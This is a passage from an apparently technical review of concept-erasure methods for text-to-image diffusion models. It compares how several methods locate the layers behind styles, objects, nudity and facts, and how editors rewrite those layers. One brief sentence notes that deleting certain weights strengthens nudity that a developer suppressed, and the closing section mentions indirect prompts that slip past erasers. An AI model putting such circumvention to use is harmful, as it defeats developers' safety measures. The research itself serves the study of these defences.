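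$$\hat W_K c = W_K c', \qquad \hat W_V c = W_V c'$$

For this prompt, the edited model would then draw the same picture as the swap. LocoEdit, the erasure method that Basu, Rezaei and colleagues built on LocoGen, aims for this result. A swap therefore previews the best removal such an edit could achieve, without changing any weights. It can't show spillover onto other prompts, because the swap affects only one picture, whereas the new matrices would apply to every prompt.

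Swapping the prompt in all the cross-attention layers amounts to prompting the model with "a painting" in the first place, so no Van Gogh appears. Swapping it in only a few located layers can at best match that removal, so the advantage of doing so has to be that it preserves more of the rest of the picture.

### Words on a sign

The clearest measurement of this trade-off is for text inside images. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues used their paired prompts to look for the layers that determine which word appears on a sign.

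In SDXL and DeepFloyd, the researchers swap the prompt in one layer at a time. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, so vectors straight from the text encoder would be the wrong input for a later block such as block 10. For this model, the researchers instead run the new prompt and save the keys and values that each block computes from the text. They then run the original prompt and replace one block's text keys and values with the saved ones. This is called activation patching, and it is the same operation used in tracing. A program that reads text from images then checks which word appeared.

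Staniszewski and colleagues found that only three of 70 layers responded in SDXL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers hold 0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% of the models' parameters, respectively. SDXL's three are layers 55 to 57, which are in the same up block as LocoGen's style layers but later in it. In DeepFloyd, layer 17 stood out across the whole set of test prompts, although LocoGen had found no stable position for style in that model.

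They then gave the new prompt to more and more of SDXL's layers. The table reports similarity to the original picture as SSIM, which compares structure and contrast and equals 1 when two pictures are identical. It reports the match with the new word as an F1 score, which combines the share of the word's characters that appear in the picture with the share of the picture's characters that belong to the word.

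| Layers given the new word | Similarity to the original picture | Match with the new word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 70 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

SDXL spells badly, so even swapping the prompt in all seventy layers reaches only 0.34. Swapping it in just three layers achieves nearly all of that gain and changes the picture far less. Advocates of localized erasure hope for this pattern, and it holds at least while the weights are unchanged.

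The researchers also tested whether the located layers read only the attribute in question, which LocoGen's scoring doesn't settle. They gave these layers a prompt with a new word and a new setting, such as a paper letter instead of a street sign. Only the word changed in the pictures. In SDXL, the pictures' CLIP score with the original setting went from 0.727 to 0.724.

Staniszewski and colleagues replaced obscene words in the prompt with harmless ones, but only for the located layers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the text in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures scored 0.018, compared with 0.015 when every layer received the clean prompt. Similarity to the original picture was 0.70 with the local swap and 0.51 with the full one. The full swap also made a man holding a sign look less angry.

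They also trained some weights, but to improve SDXL's spelling rather than to erase a concept. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Training the three located layers steadily improved the quality of the text. Training all the cross-attention layers worked faster at first, but after about 20 epochs the pictures lost their variety, and raising the training set to 200,000 images didn't prevent this. Other sets of three adjacent layers did clearly worse than the located ones, and some left the model spelling worse than before. This rules out the explanation that training any three layers would have helped.

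Lettering is an easier case than artistic style, though. The word on a sign occupies a small part of the picture, and the model can change it without changing anything else, whereas Van Gogh's style covers the whole picture.

### When the prompt leaves the choice open

Prompt swapping locates the layers that read a concept's name, but models also generate attributes that the prompt doesn't specify. For example, "a photo of a person" leaves gender, age and race open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where the model determines such attributes.

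The researchers generated images from prompts that didn't specify gender and used a classifier to label the gender in each image. For every layer, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that label from the layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on self-attention layers were generally more accurate than probes on cross-attention layers, and the best were near the middle block. This makes sense because the prompts contain no word for gender that could influence the image through cross-attention. The researchers suggest that self-attention combines chance details of the starting noise, such as a hint of lipstick or a hairstyle, into one consistent person.

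An accurate probe shows only that a layer contains the information. To test whether that information affects the pictures, Zaleska and colleagues steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction the probe had learned. They then measured how far the pictures remained from a reference distribution of groups, with 0 as a perfect match. For gender, the unsteered model scored 0.564. Steering after cross-attention reduced this to 0.365, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085. Steering after self-attention also gave the closer match for age and race.

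One of the probe examples overlaps with LocoGen's "facts". SDXL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden when prompted for the USA president. LocoGen placed control of this prompt in a few cross-attention layers from layer 45 onwards. The probes selected 20 of the 70 self-attention layers, and steering those towards Obama succeeded in 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. The two results are compatible, because LocoGen found where supplying a new name can change who is drawn, while the probes found where the president's identity can be detected when the prompt gives no name.

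Zaleska and colleagues go further and argue that the model uses different mechanisms for named and unnamed attributes. They trained probes to distinguish pictures of men generated from "a photo of a man" from pictures of men generated from prompts that didn't specify gender. The probes were right 62% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes for younger people were right 89% of the time. But the prompts differ in wording, so the probes may simply detect the extra word.

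For erasure, the distinction matters most with nudity, because a prompt that doesn't mention nudity has no name to swap out. The finding fits the better results that Gandikota and colleagues got on nudity with ESD-u, which doesn't edit the cross-attention layers.

Yet the advantage of self-attention did not carry over when Zaleska and colleagues changed the weights with LoRA fine-tuning. Self-attention did better for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse for age (0.770 against 0.681) and race (0.524 against 0.449). For age, fine-tuning self-attention left the model slightly further from the reference than no training at all (0.752). Fine-tuning cross-attention layers that prompt swapping had located did better than fine-tuning randomly chosen ones on all three attributes, but the margins were small: 0.515 against 0.542 for gender, 0.699 against 0.733 for age and 0.485 against 0.537 for race.

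## Ranking layers by contribution, gradient or learned feature

Causal tracing and prompt swapping need a new batch of images for every layer or window they test. Other methods use less compute by scoring every layer from a single set of runs and selecting the layers that score highest. Some of these scores only measure activity inside the model while it generates the concept. They are correlational, because a layer can be very active with little effect on the image. Gradients are closer to causal evidence because they predict how a small change to the weights would alter the result, but the prediction may fail for a change as large as an erasure. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends mostly on whether anyone has checked it by intervening on the layers.

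### Attention contribution in diffusion transformers

Zarei and colleagues score each block of a diffusion transformer by how much the concept's name adds to the image there. The attention weight on the name would be a poor measure of this, because a word can receive a lot of attention and still have a small value vector. Zarei and colleagues instead measure the length of the vector that arrives. In a given block, the contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

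$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\|_2$$

The sum runs over the block's $H$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. For head $h$, $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the image token to the word, $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector, and $W^h_o$ converts the head's output back into image features. Because the sum is inside the norm, opposing contributions from different heads cancel out.

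For "Albert Einstein walking in the street", the program computes this for the tokens of "Albert Einstein", then averages over all the image tokens and then over prompts and random seeds to get one number per block. The experimenter chooses $K$, and the $K$ blocks with the highest numbers are the located blocks.

The score has two weaknesses. It measures how much a block adds, not what it adds, so a long vector might encode only that the image contains a person, or later blocks might overwrite it. The score also counts only the tokens of the name. PixArt-α and FLUX both use T5 text encoders, and *Uni-AdaVD* found that FLUX's encoder spreads a concept over the whole prompt. Some information about Einstein may therefore reach the image through the token for "walking", which the score doesn't count.

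Because the ranking is correlational, Zarei and colleagues check it with a prompt swap. They generate the pictures again, but give the located blocks the neutral prompt "a person walking in the street". In PixArt-α, the swap works as it does in LocoGen. In FLUX, they run both the original and neutral prompts, then copy the text stream's input from the neutral run into the located blocks of the original run. The check isolates the located blocks less well in FLUX, because a swap in one block can also change the input to later blocks.

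### Some concepts need many more blocks than others

The captions used for tracing included no celebrities, trademarked characters or nudity. Zarei and colleagues included all three in their dataset, LOCK (Localization of Knowledge), which covers 1,108 artists from the WikiArt website, 30 celebrities, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of nudity, violence and other sensitive content, 20 landmarks and 40 animals. Each target has one set of prompts for computing the ranking and another for checking it. For each artist, the first set has 20 prompts and the second has 30. Every prompt has a neutral version, in which "a character" replaces Batman or "a painting" replaces the artist's style.

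Swapping the prompt in the top four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. A style counted as removed when the pictures were about as far from it, by the CSD measure, as pictures whose prompts never mentioned the artist. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. The first premise, that a few layers control the concept, holds much better for most artists than for Van Gogh, whose style is the usual test case in erasure papers.

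Artists with simple, abstract styles, such as Patrick Caulfield, seemed to need fewer blocks than artists with detailed or textured styles. The evidence for this is thin, since Zarei and colleagues grouped the artists by the number of blocks they needed, then gave GPT-4o the lists and asked whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work.

The effect of the swap also depended on the kind of concept. For FLUX, a vision-language model checked each picture for the target. As the swap covered more of the 57 blocks, the target disappeared much faster for copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals. For the characters, a swap in only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score. The located blocks fell in a narrow part of SANA, a transformer with just 10 blocks, but were more scattered in PixArt-α.

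LocoGen found a single window for all styles in Stable Diffusion, so a separate search for each artist was unnecessary. The results for PixArt-α suggest that such a search would be more useful there, at least for choosing how many blocks to edit. But the ranking doesn't determine that number. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right $K$ still takes prompt swaps and an outside measure such as CSD, the compute-intensive procedure that the ranking was meant to avoid. In their own erasure experiment, they edit five blocks for every artist.

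It is also unclear whether each artist needs a different list of blocks. Certain blocks in PixArt-α repeatedly ranked near the top across concepts, so an eraser that always edited those blocks might do nearly as well as one that computed a new ranking for each concept.

### Against a brute-force search

Zarei and colleagues compared the shortcut with a search over PixArt-α's blocks. The search tried all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best window lowered the CLIP score for style by 0.0232, from 0.2255 to 0.2023, while the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. The CSD score started at 0.8481 and fell by 0.0812 with the best window and by 0.0700 with the top-ranked blocks.

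The ranking thus achieved about 85% of the best window's effect and was about 28 times faster. Zarei and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair given the speedup, but the result is less reassuring about how well the ranking selects blocks. The "brute-force" search tried only 28 of the 376,740 ways to choose six blocks out of 28. The ranking could pick any six, yet it did worse than a set of consecutive blocks. The blocks where the name adds most to the image are evidently not quite the blocks where withholding the name matters most. The comparison doesn't include a score for six random blocks, which would show how much of the 85% is due to the ranking.

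### Scoring single weights

A gradient can score parts of the network much smaller than a block. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) ask how setting individual weights to zero would affect a concept. Let $J(c, w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ responds to the concept $c$. For erasure, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise predictions for the concept's name and for an empty prompt, so $J$ is large when the name changes the prediction a lot.

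Measuring the effect of every weight directly would take far too long. Earlier work that estimated such effects for image classifiers needed 100,000 partly disabled models to explain a single prediction, and a diffusion model is slower to run. Nguyen and colleagues use a first-order approximation instead. If $\tilde w$ is the model with a small set $S$ of weights set to zero, then

$$J(c, w) - J(c, \tilde w) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J(c, w)}{\partial w_i}$$

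Each term in the sum is one weight's score, and a single forward and backward pass gives all the scores. Deleting a weight with a positive score should weaken the concept, while deleting one with a negative score should strengthen it.

Unlike attention contribution, this predicts the effect of an intervention, and Nguyen and colleagues tested the prediction. They deleted random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times and found that the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the real ones. The approximation could be worse for the highest-scoring weights, which are the ones an eraser deletes. Even so, deleting 0.1% of the weights this way cut a classifier's average accuracy on the erased object from 78.2% to 1.8%, over the same ten classes that Gandikota and colleagues used. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 71.2%.

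Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localized in a small number of parameters. The first premise is instead about layers, and a concept could depend on only one weight in a thousand and still depend on every layer. Their rule limits how many weights the eraser may delete from each row of each weight matrix, so the deleted weights cannot be concentrated in one place.

Their comparison of layer types says more about where to edit. They applied the same procedure to one type of layer at a time and averaged over the ten objects:

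| Weights deleted from | Accuracy on the erased object | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feedforward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention layers | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Deleting weights from feedforward layers removed the most of the target and did the least damage, while deleting them from cross-attention, the most common fixed choice, left more of the target and did much more damage. But UCE, which also edits only cross-attention, erased objects well in the same study, averaging 3.3% on the erased object and 78.9% on the others. Cross-attention therefore seems to suit edits that redirect a name to something else, but not deletion. The best layers depend on the kind of edit, so a ranking that predicts the effect of deletion may be a poor guide for methods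 that rewrite or fine-tune weights.

The weights with negative scores are the more novel part of this work. Nguyen and colleagues found them for an object using five photographs of it and the model's ordinary training loss. Deleting the weights with the most negative scores made the object appear more reliably. The classifier recognized only 7.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cassette players before the deletion and 27.6% after it. For chain saws, the figure rose from 69.0% to 98.2%. The same procedure raised the number of exposed body parts detected in a standard set of pictures from 798 to 991, so anyone with the model's weights could use it to bring out content that a developer wants to suppress.

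An eraser can use these weights too, by strengthening them. Doubling their values cut accuracy on the target object to 3.5% and left the others at 70.6%, while deleting the positive weights instead gave 1.6% and 70.4%. The result depends on the multiplier, since 1.5 had almost no effect and 3 cut accuracy on the other objects to 35.8%. Doubling removed the object without changing the weights that help produce it. Tracing and contribution rankings could not have led to this edit, because they identify only layers that supply the concept.

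### Gradients that choose a layer

Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) uses gradients to choose one whole layer. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, start with two sets of captioned images, one showing what the model should forget and the other what it should keep. For each layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, they compute

$$\mathrm{Importance}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}}\|_2}{\|\theta_l\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Alignment}(l) = \cos\!\big(\nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

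A layer's importance is the size of the forgetting loss's gradient divided by the size of the layer's weights. The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in those weights. Alignment compares the direction that affects the target with the direction that affects everything else. If the two are nearly at right angles, a small step along the first should leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

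The candidates are the layers on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other layer beats on both measures. SLUG computes the gradient only once, moves a candidate's weights along it, and uses a binary search to find how far to move them.

This rule is meant to find a place where changing the weights would remove the concept and do little harm, rather than the place where the model produces the concept. Importance is therefore closer to the third premise, about the most effective place to edit, than to the first, and alignment is an attempt to predict spillover.

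For Stable Diffusion, SLUG edits a layer of the CLIP text encoder, using gradients from CLIP's task of matching images with captions. To erase a celebrity, Cai and colleagues collect between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures of that person from the web. They compute the gradients without the denoiser, but use ten generated pictures to help choose the step size. After they erased Elon Musk from Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompts with his name produced pictures of electronic circuits, while Mark Zuckerberg still looked like himself in generated pictures.

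They also tested SLUG on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built on a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned to draw 20 objects in 60 styles. SLUG removed the target style from 86.3% of pictures, and the model still drew the other styles correctly 84.6% of the time. ESD removed the target style more often (98.6%) but preserved the other styles slightly less often (81.0%). SLUG took 39 seconds, and ESD took 6,163 seconds.

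Cai and colleagues compared different ways of choosing the layer by testing them on CLIP alone, used as a classifier. They erased five celebrities, one at a time, and measured how well CLIP still recognized everyday objects and celebrity faces. With every choice in the table below, accuracy on the erased person fell to zero.

| Layers changed | Accuracy on objects | Accuracy on celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
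| None (original CLIP) | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| One layer, chosen by both measures (SLUG) | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| One layer, chosen by importance alone | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| One layer, chosen by alignment alone | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| One layer, chosen at random | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| All layers | 59.7% | 53.7% |

Choosing the layer with the greatest importance was worse than choosing one at random. A layer with a strong gradient affects the target a lot, but it may affect everything else just as much. This is a serious concern for any method that ranks layers by how strongly they are involved and ignores what else they do, including ranking by attention contribution.

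The all-layers row also complicates the case for localized erasure. Spreading the change over the whole network preserved objects as well as SLUG did and was 4.6 points worse on faces. Changing one badly chosen layer did far more harm than changing all of them, as one would expect if an edit confined to one layer has to be larger. The comparison also measures how well CLIP labels photographs, and the best layer to edit for preserving that ability may not be the best for preserving a generator's pictures.

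RAZOR (2026) also uses gradients from examples to forget and examples to keep, but it ranks modules of the text encoder and updates several. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran RAZOR's published code on Stable Diffusion 3 and found almost no effect. Averaged over six concepts, the share of pictures without the target concept rose from 31.4% to 34.1%. The eraser from *High-Level Representation Misdirection*, which edits only the CLIP encoder, reached 35.2%. These edits may have had little effect because, as with tracing in SDXL, the model's other text encoders still pass on the concept.

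### Choosing a block by its learned features

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what a layer's activity represents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to solve this problem. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, and many of those features have a recognizable meaning. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) uses such features to choose which block to fine-tune.

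The main model is SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. The only candidates are four of its cross-attention blocks, for which an earlier study had trained autoencoders on the difference between each block's input and output. That study linked down.2.1 to overall composition, mid.0 to low-level semantics, up.0.0 to structural detail, and up.0.1 to colour and style.

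To find the block for nudity, Xiahou and colleagues run prompts with and without nudity and record the average activation $\mu$ of every feature. For each set of prompts, they then compute every feature's share $p_f$ of its block's total activation. The relevance of feature $f$ to the concept is the difference between its two shares:

$$S_f = p_f^{\text{with}} - p_f^{\text{without}}, \qquad p_f = \frac{\mu_f}{\sum_g \mu_g}$$

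The sum is over all features $g$ in the same block. The rule selects the block that contains the single highest-scoring feature. In both SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, this was down.2.1 for nudity, churches and parachutes, and up.0.1 for Van Gogh.

The score is correlational, but there is some causal evidence for the features behind it. Suppressing feature 4913 in down.2.1 removed nudity from pictures, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches did not remove churches. Xiahou and colleagues suggest this is because a church has distinct parts, such as spires and walls. The method links eight features to churches in SDXL-Turbo, compared with two for nudity. The rule for choosing a block doesn't account for how many features a concept is spread across, so it could select a block where one feature stands out over a block that contributes more but divides the concept among many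 features.

The locations agree with those from prompt swapping. In SDXL, LocoGen located style in the first up block and objects in the last down block, which contain up.0.1 and down.2.1. Prompt swapping withholds the concept's name and checks how the image changes, while the other method compares activations without intervening on the model. Their agreement supports the second premise, that localization finds the layers that matter, although a choice among four candidates is a coarse test of it.

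To erase a concept, Xiahou and colleagues multiply the relevant features by a negative number and convert the result back into the block's normal output. They then fine-tune the block to produce that corrected output without the autoencoder. With one-step generation, the target was absent from 80.0% of pictures across the four concepts, compared with 43.7% for the next best method. It's hard to attribute this result to the choice of block, because the training signal is also new and the paper doesn't report fine-tuning a different block for the same concept.

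Editing one block can still change many parameters, because each of these blocks contains self-attention and feedforward layers as well as cross-attention. Concept Acupuncturist changes 13.6% of the U-Net's parameters, slightly more than the 13.3% that UCE changes by editing cross-attention throughout the network.

Location did help when Xiahou and colleagues erased two concepts. Nudity and Van Gogh are in different blocks, so the team could put both edited blocks into one model without further training, and removal stayed at 98.4% for nudity and 92.8% for Van Gogh. Churches and parachutes share a block, and erasing one after the other lowered removal of churches from 80% to 64%. In both cases, images of other things differed more from the original model's than after a single erasure.

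### Comparing a concept with an empty prompt

Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in a task by scanning people while they perform it and while they rest. Li and colleagues copied this design in November 2026 for an eraser called CeFlune. They use the prompt "parachute" as the task and an empty prompt as rest. They compare linear modules, each made up of a weight matrix and its bias, such as the key matrix of one cross-attention layer.

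A module's response at one denoising step is $\psi(h^{\text{out}}) - \psi(h^{\text{in}})$, where $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are its input and output. The definition of $\psi$ leaves out entries that are practically zero. When every entry counts, it reduces to

$$\psi(h) = \frac{\sum_n |h_n|}{\|h\|_2}$$

This is large when activity is spread evenly over many entries and small when a few entries dominate. Doubling every entry does not change it, so it measures the pattern of activity regardless of its overall strength.

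CeFlune records each module's response over the whole generation process and averages it over 60 random seeds. It then uses Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the responses for "parachute" and for the empty prompt rise and fall together. It selects the modules whose responses show no significant correlation at the 5% level. For parachutes and for churches, this left six modules in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

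This rule has the loosest connection to the concept of any in this section. Two series can fail to correlate because one is noisy or nearly flat. The empty prompt is also a poor contrast, because a module that responds to any prompt will look responsive to parachutes. LOCK's neutral twins avoid this by changing only the name. When Li and colleagues located 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories shared most of their modules, with an overlap of up to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The selection was also unstable with few seeds. The modules chosen from a single seed had an average overlap of only 0.20 with those chosen from all 60.

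Yet CeFlune, unlike most of the other methods, has been tested by comparing erasure at located and random places in an image generator. Li and colleagues applied the same training to both kinds of module in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the results over six concepts. Training the located modules removed the target from 96.8% of pictures, compared with 67.1% for an equal number of random modules and 74.5% for random modules with about as many parameters. Prompt match on everyday captions, measured by CLIP score times 100, was slightly lower with the located modules, at 24.6 against 25.1 and 25.2. That small difference does not easily explain the large gap in removal, so the result supports the third premise, that located layers are effective places to edit, although random modules are a weaker baseline than a sensible fixed choice.

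Other interventions suggest that the located modules are not specific to their concepts. When Li and colleagues replaced the modules' outputs with those from the empty prompt, the target was absent from 83.3% of pictures, but the score on everyday captions fell from 25.8 to 17.5. Setting the modules' weights to zero removed the target from 87.5% of pictures and lowered the score to 21.5. Fine-tuning reduced the score less on average, but not for every concept. CeFlune removed parachutes from 100% of pictures by changing only about 1% of the model's parameters, but the score fell to 19.6. ESD changed 76% of the parameters and removed parachutes from 90% of pictures, with a score of 25.1.

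## Erasers that rewrite only the located layers

Causal tracing identified the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and prompt swapping a few cross-attention layers in the denoiser. Basu and colleagues built the eraser DiffQuickFix on the first result, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues built LocoEdit on the second. Both erasers compute their new weights with the same formula, which can also be used to work out how an edit affects prompts that don't name the target. Choosing fewer layers in LocoEdit only reduces how many layers pass the effect on to the picture, and the same prompts are still affected.

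### DiffQuickFix

In a self-attention layer, DiffQuickFix rewrites only the output matrix, which converts the result of the attention step into the layer's output. It does not change the other three weight matrices, which produce the queries, keys and values.

The user supplies pairs of captions, one with the concept and one with its anchor, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For pair $i$, let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last token of the concept's name, and let $a_i$ be the corresponding vector for the anchor. The original matrix $W'$ turns the anchor's vector into $v_i = W'a_i$. The new matrix $W$ should turn the concept's vector into that same output, so that the rest of the encoder treats "Van Gogh" as if it were "painting". It should also stay close to $W'$, because every other prompt passes through it too. Regularized least squares combines the two aims:

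$$\min_W \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wk_i - v_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|_2^2$$

The first term measures how far the concept's outputs are from the anchor's. The second penalizes changes to the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (Wk_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top + \lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side gives

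$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists because $\lambda$ is positive. The edit needs no images or training steps, an advantage that *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also notes for UCE. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, DiffQuickFix takes less than a second and is about a thousand times faster than ESD or Concept Ablation.

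### What the formula does to other prompts

With a single pair, the solution simplifies. For any vector $x$ that reaches the new matrix, the output is

$$Wx = W'x + \frac{k^\top x}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}\,(v - W'k)$$

The bracket is the full change from "Van Gogh" to "painting". The fraction determines how much of that change applies to $x$, based on how far $x$ points in the direction of $k$. The edit affects every vector that is not at right angles to $k$.

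Suppose that vectors have just two entries, the original matrix is the identity ($W' = I$), the target is $k = (1, 0)$, its new output should be $v = (0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The formula gives

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Unrelated concept (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
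| Related concept (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 1.33) |

The edit almost fully substitutes the target and leaves the unrelated concept unchanged. But the related concept loses nearly all of its first entry, and its output moves 80% as far as the target's. If "Monet" overlapped this much with "Van Gogh", erasing one artist would seriously damage the other.

A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem because it weakens removal along with spillover. With $\lambda = 1$, the target receives half of the intended change and the related concept receives 40%, the same ratio as before.

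UCE limits spillover with extra terms in its objective, which, as *Empty SPACE* explains, keep the outputs for other chosen concepts where they were. Adding (0.8, 0.6) to the example as a concept to preserve brings its output back to about (0.66, 0.74), while the target's output still moves most of the way, to (0.19, 0.81). However, the unrelated concept's output now moves from (0, 1) to (0.84, 0.16). Two dimensions leave little room to change one output without affecting others, whereas real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Even so, the added terms protect only the listed concepts, and neither DiffQuickFix nor LocoEdit has such terms.

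### LocoEdit

LocoEdit applies the DiffQuickFix formula to the key and value matrices of the layers that LocoGen located, but takes the vectors from the text encoder's final output. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", $k_i$ is the text vector at the last token of the name, and $a_i$ is the corresponding vector when the anchor replaces the name. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for every model.

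Since each desired output is $v_i = W'a_i$, the original matrix can be factored out of the solution:

$$W = W'M, \qquad M = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i a_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

All the cross-attention layers of a U-Net receive the same text vectors, so $M$ is the same for every layer, and for both keys and values. Editing layers with LocoEdit therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving their weights unchanged and applying one fixed linear map to the text vectors they receive.

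This bears on the fourth premise, that confining the change to the located layers limits spillover. If $M$ distorts "Monet", it does so in whichever layers the eraser edits. Editing two layers instead of sixteen can still reduce the damage, because the other fourteen receive "Monet" undistorted. But those layers also receive "Van Gogh" unchanged, so localization helps only if the chosen layers matter much more for the target than for everything that overlaps with it.

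The map $M$ also only approximates a real prompt swap, because it is fitted only to the last token of the concept's name, whereas LocoGen replaced all the text vectors in the chosen layers. The tokens after the name also carry some information about Van Gogh, but the edit changes their vectors only as far as they resemble the vector for "Gogh", so some overlap between the vectors helps with removal. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd to this reliance on one token.

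DiffQuickFix avoids the problem by editing the encoder's first layer, before most of the spreading happens, but every cross-attention layer in the denoiser then receives the altered text encoding. Although it changes only one matrix, with far fewer weights than LocoEdit changes, its effect on the denoiser is closer to that of a swap in all the layers.

LocoEdit rewrites both keys and values, though they may not matter equally. *Uni-AdaVD* found that in joint-attention models, swapping a prompt's values changes the subject's identity much more than swapping its keys. If U-Nets behave the same way, most of LocoEdit's effect comes from the value matrices.

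### Results in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues tested DiffQuickFix on five artists, including Van Gogh and Monet, and five objects, including R2D2 and Grumpy Cat. They measured removal with the CLIP score between images generated after the edit and the erased concept's name. Scores fell about as far as with ESD and Concept Ablation. The same edit applied to the encoder's later self-attention layers had little effect.

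Erasing several concepts at once only requires more pairs in the sums. Basu and colleagues erased all ten concepts in one edit and got scores similar to those from single edits. They also erased 50 artists whom Stable Diffusion imitates well, and the CLIP score with the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The method can also replace outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States. The CLIP score with the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

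To check for spillover, they erased each of the ten concepts separately and generated pictures of the other nine. The CLIP scores between these pictures and their captions hardly changed. This result is encouraging, but the test is not sensitive. An average over nine mostly unrelated concepts can hide damage to a closely related one, such as Grumpy Cat when "cat" is erased. CLIP also compares each picture with its whole caption, so a painting of a river could score well even if it had lost much of its resemblance to a Monet.

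On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues compared LocoEdit with DiffQuickFix, ESD and Concept Ablation. LocoEdit did about as well as the others on styles and slightly worse on objects. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because LocoEdit changes an object's distinctive features and keeps the rest, which is enough to remove what is trademarked. On facts, LocoEdit did better than DiffQuickFix, the only other method compared. Its effect on style was largest in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

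Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also measured how well the edited models followed 320 ordinary prompts, which placed each of 80 everyday objects in four settings, such as a beach or a forest. The table gives the average CLIP score.

| Model | After erasing a style | After erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |

After style edits, LocoEdit lowered the score by 0.05 points and DiffQuickFix by 0.43. The two removed styles about equally well, so this gives some support to the fourth premise. After object edits, the drops were nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.72, and LocoEdit was slightly less effective at removing the objects. The prompts are also an easy test for style edits, because none of them is for a painting. The results show that the model can still generate beaches and forests after Van Gogh's style is erased,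 but not whether it can still imitate Monet's.

### Prompts that avoid the name

Both erasers fit their edit to the concept's name, so indirect prompts are an obvious weakness. Basu and colleagues report that, after editing with DiffQuickFix, the model did not produce a Van Gogh for the misspelling "van gog" or for "Dutch artist with one ear". The second result is odd because the description shares no words with the name. Either the original model didn't produce a Van Gogh for that description, or the edit also affected words it didn't target.

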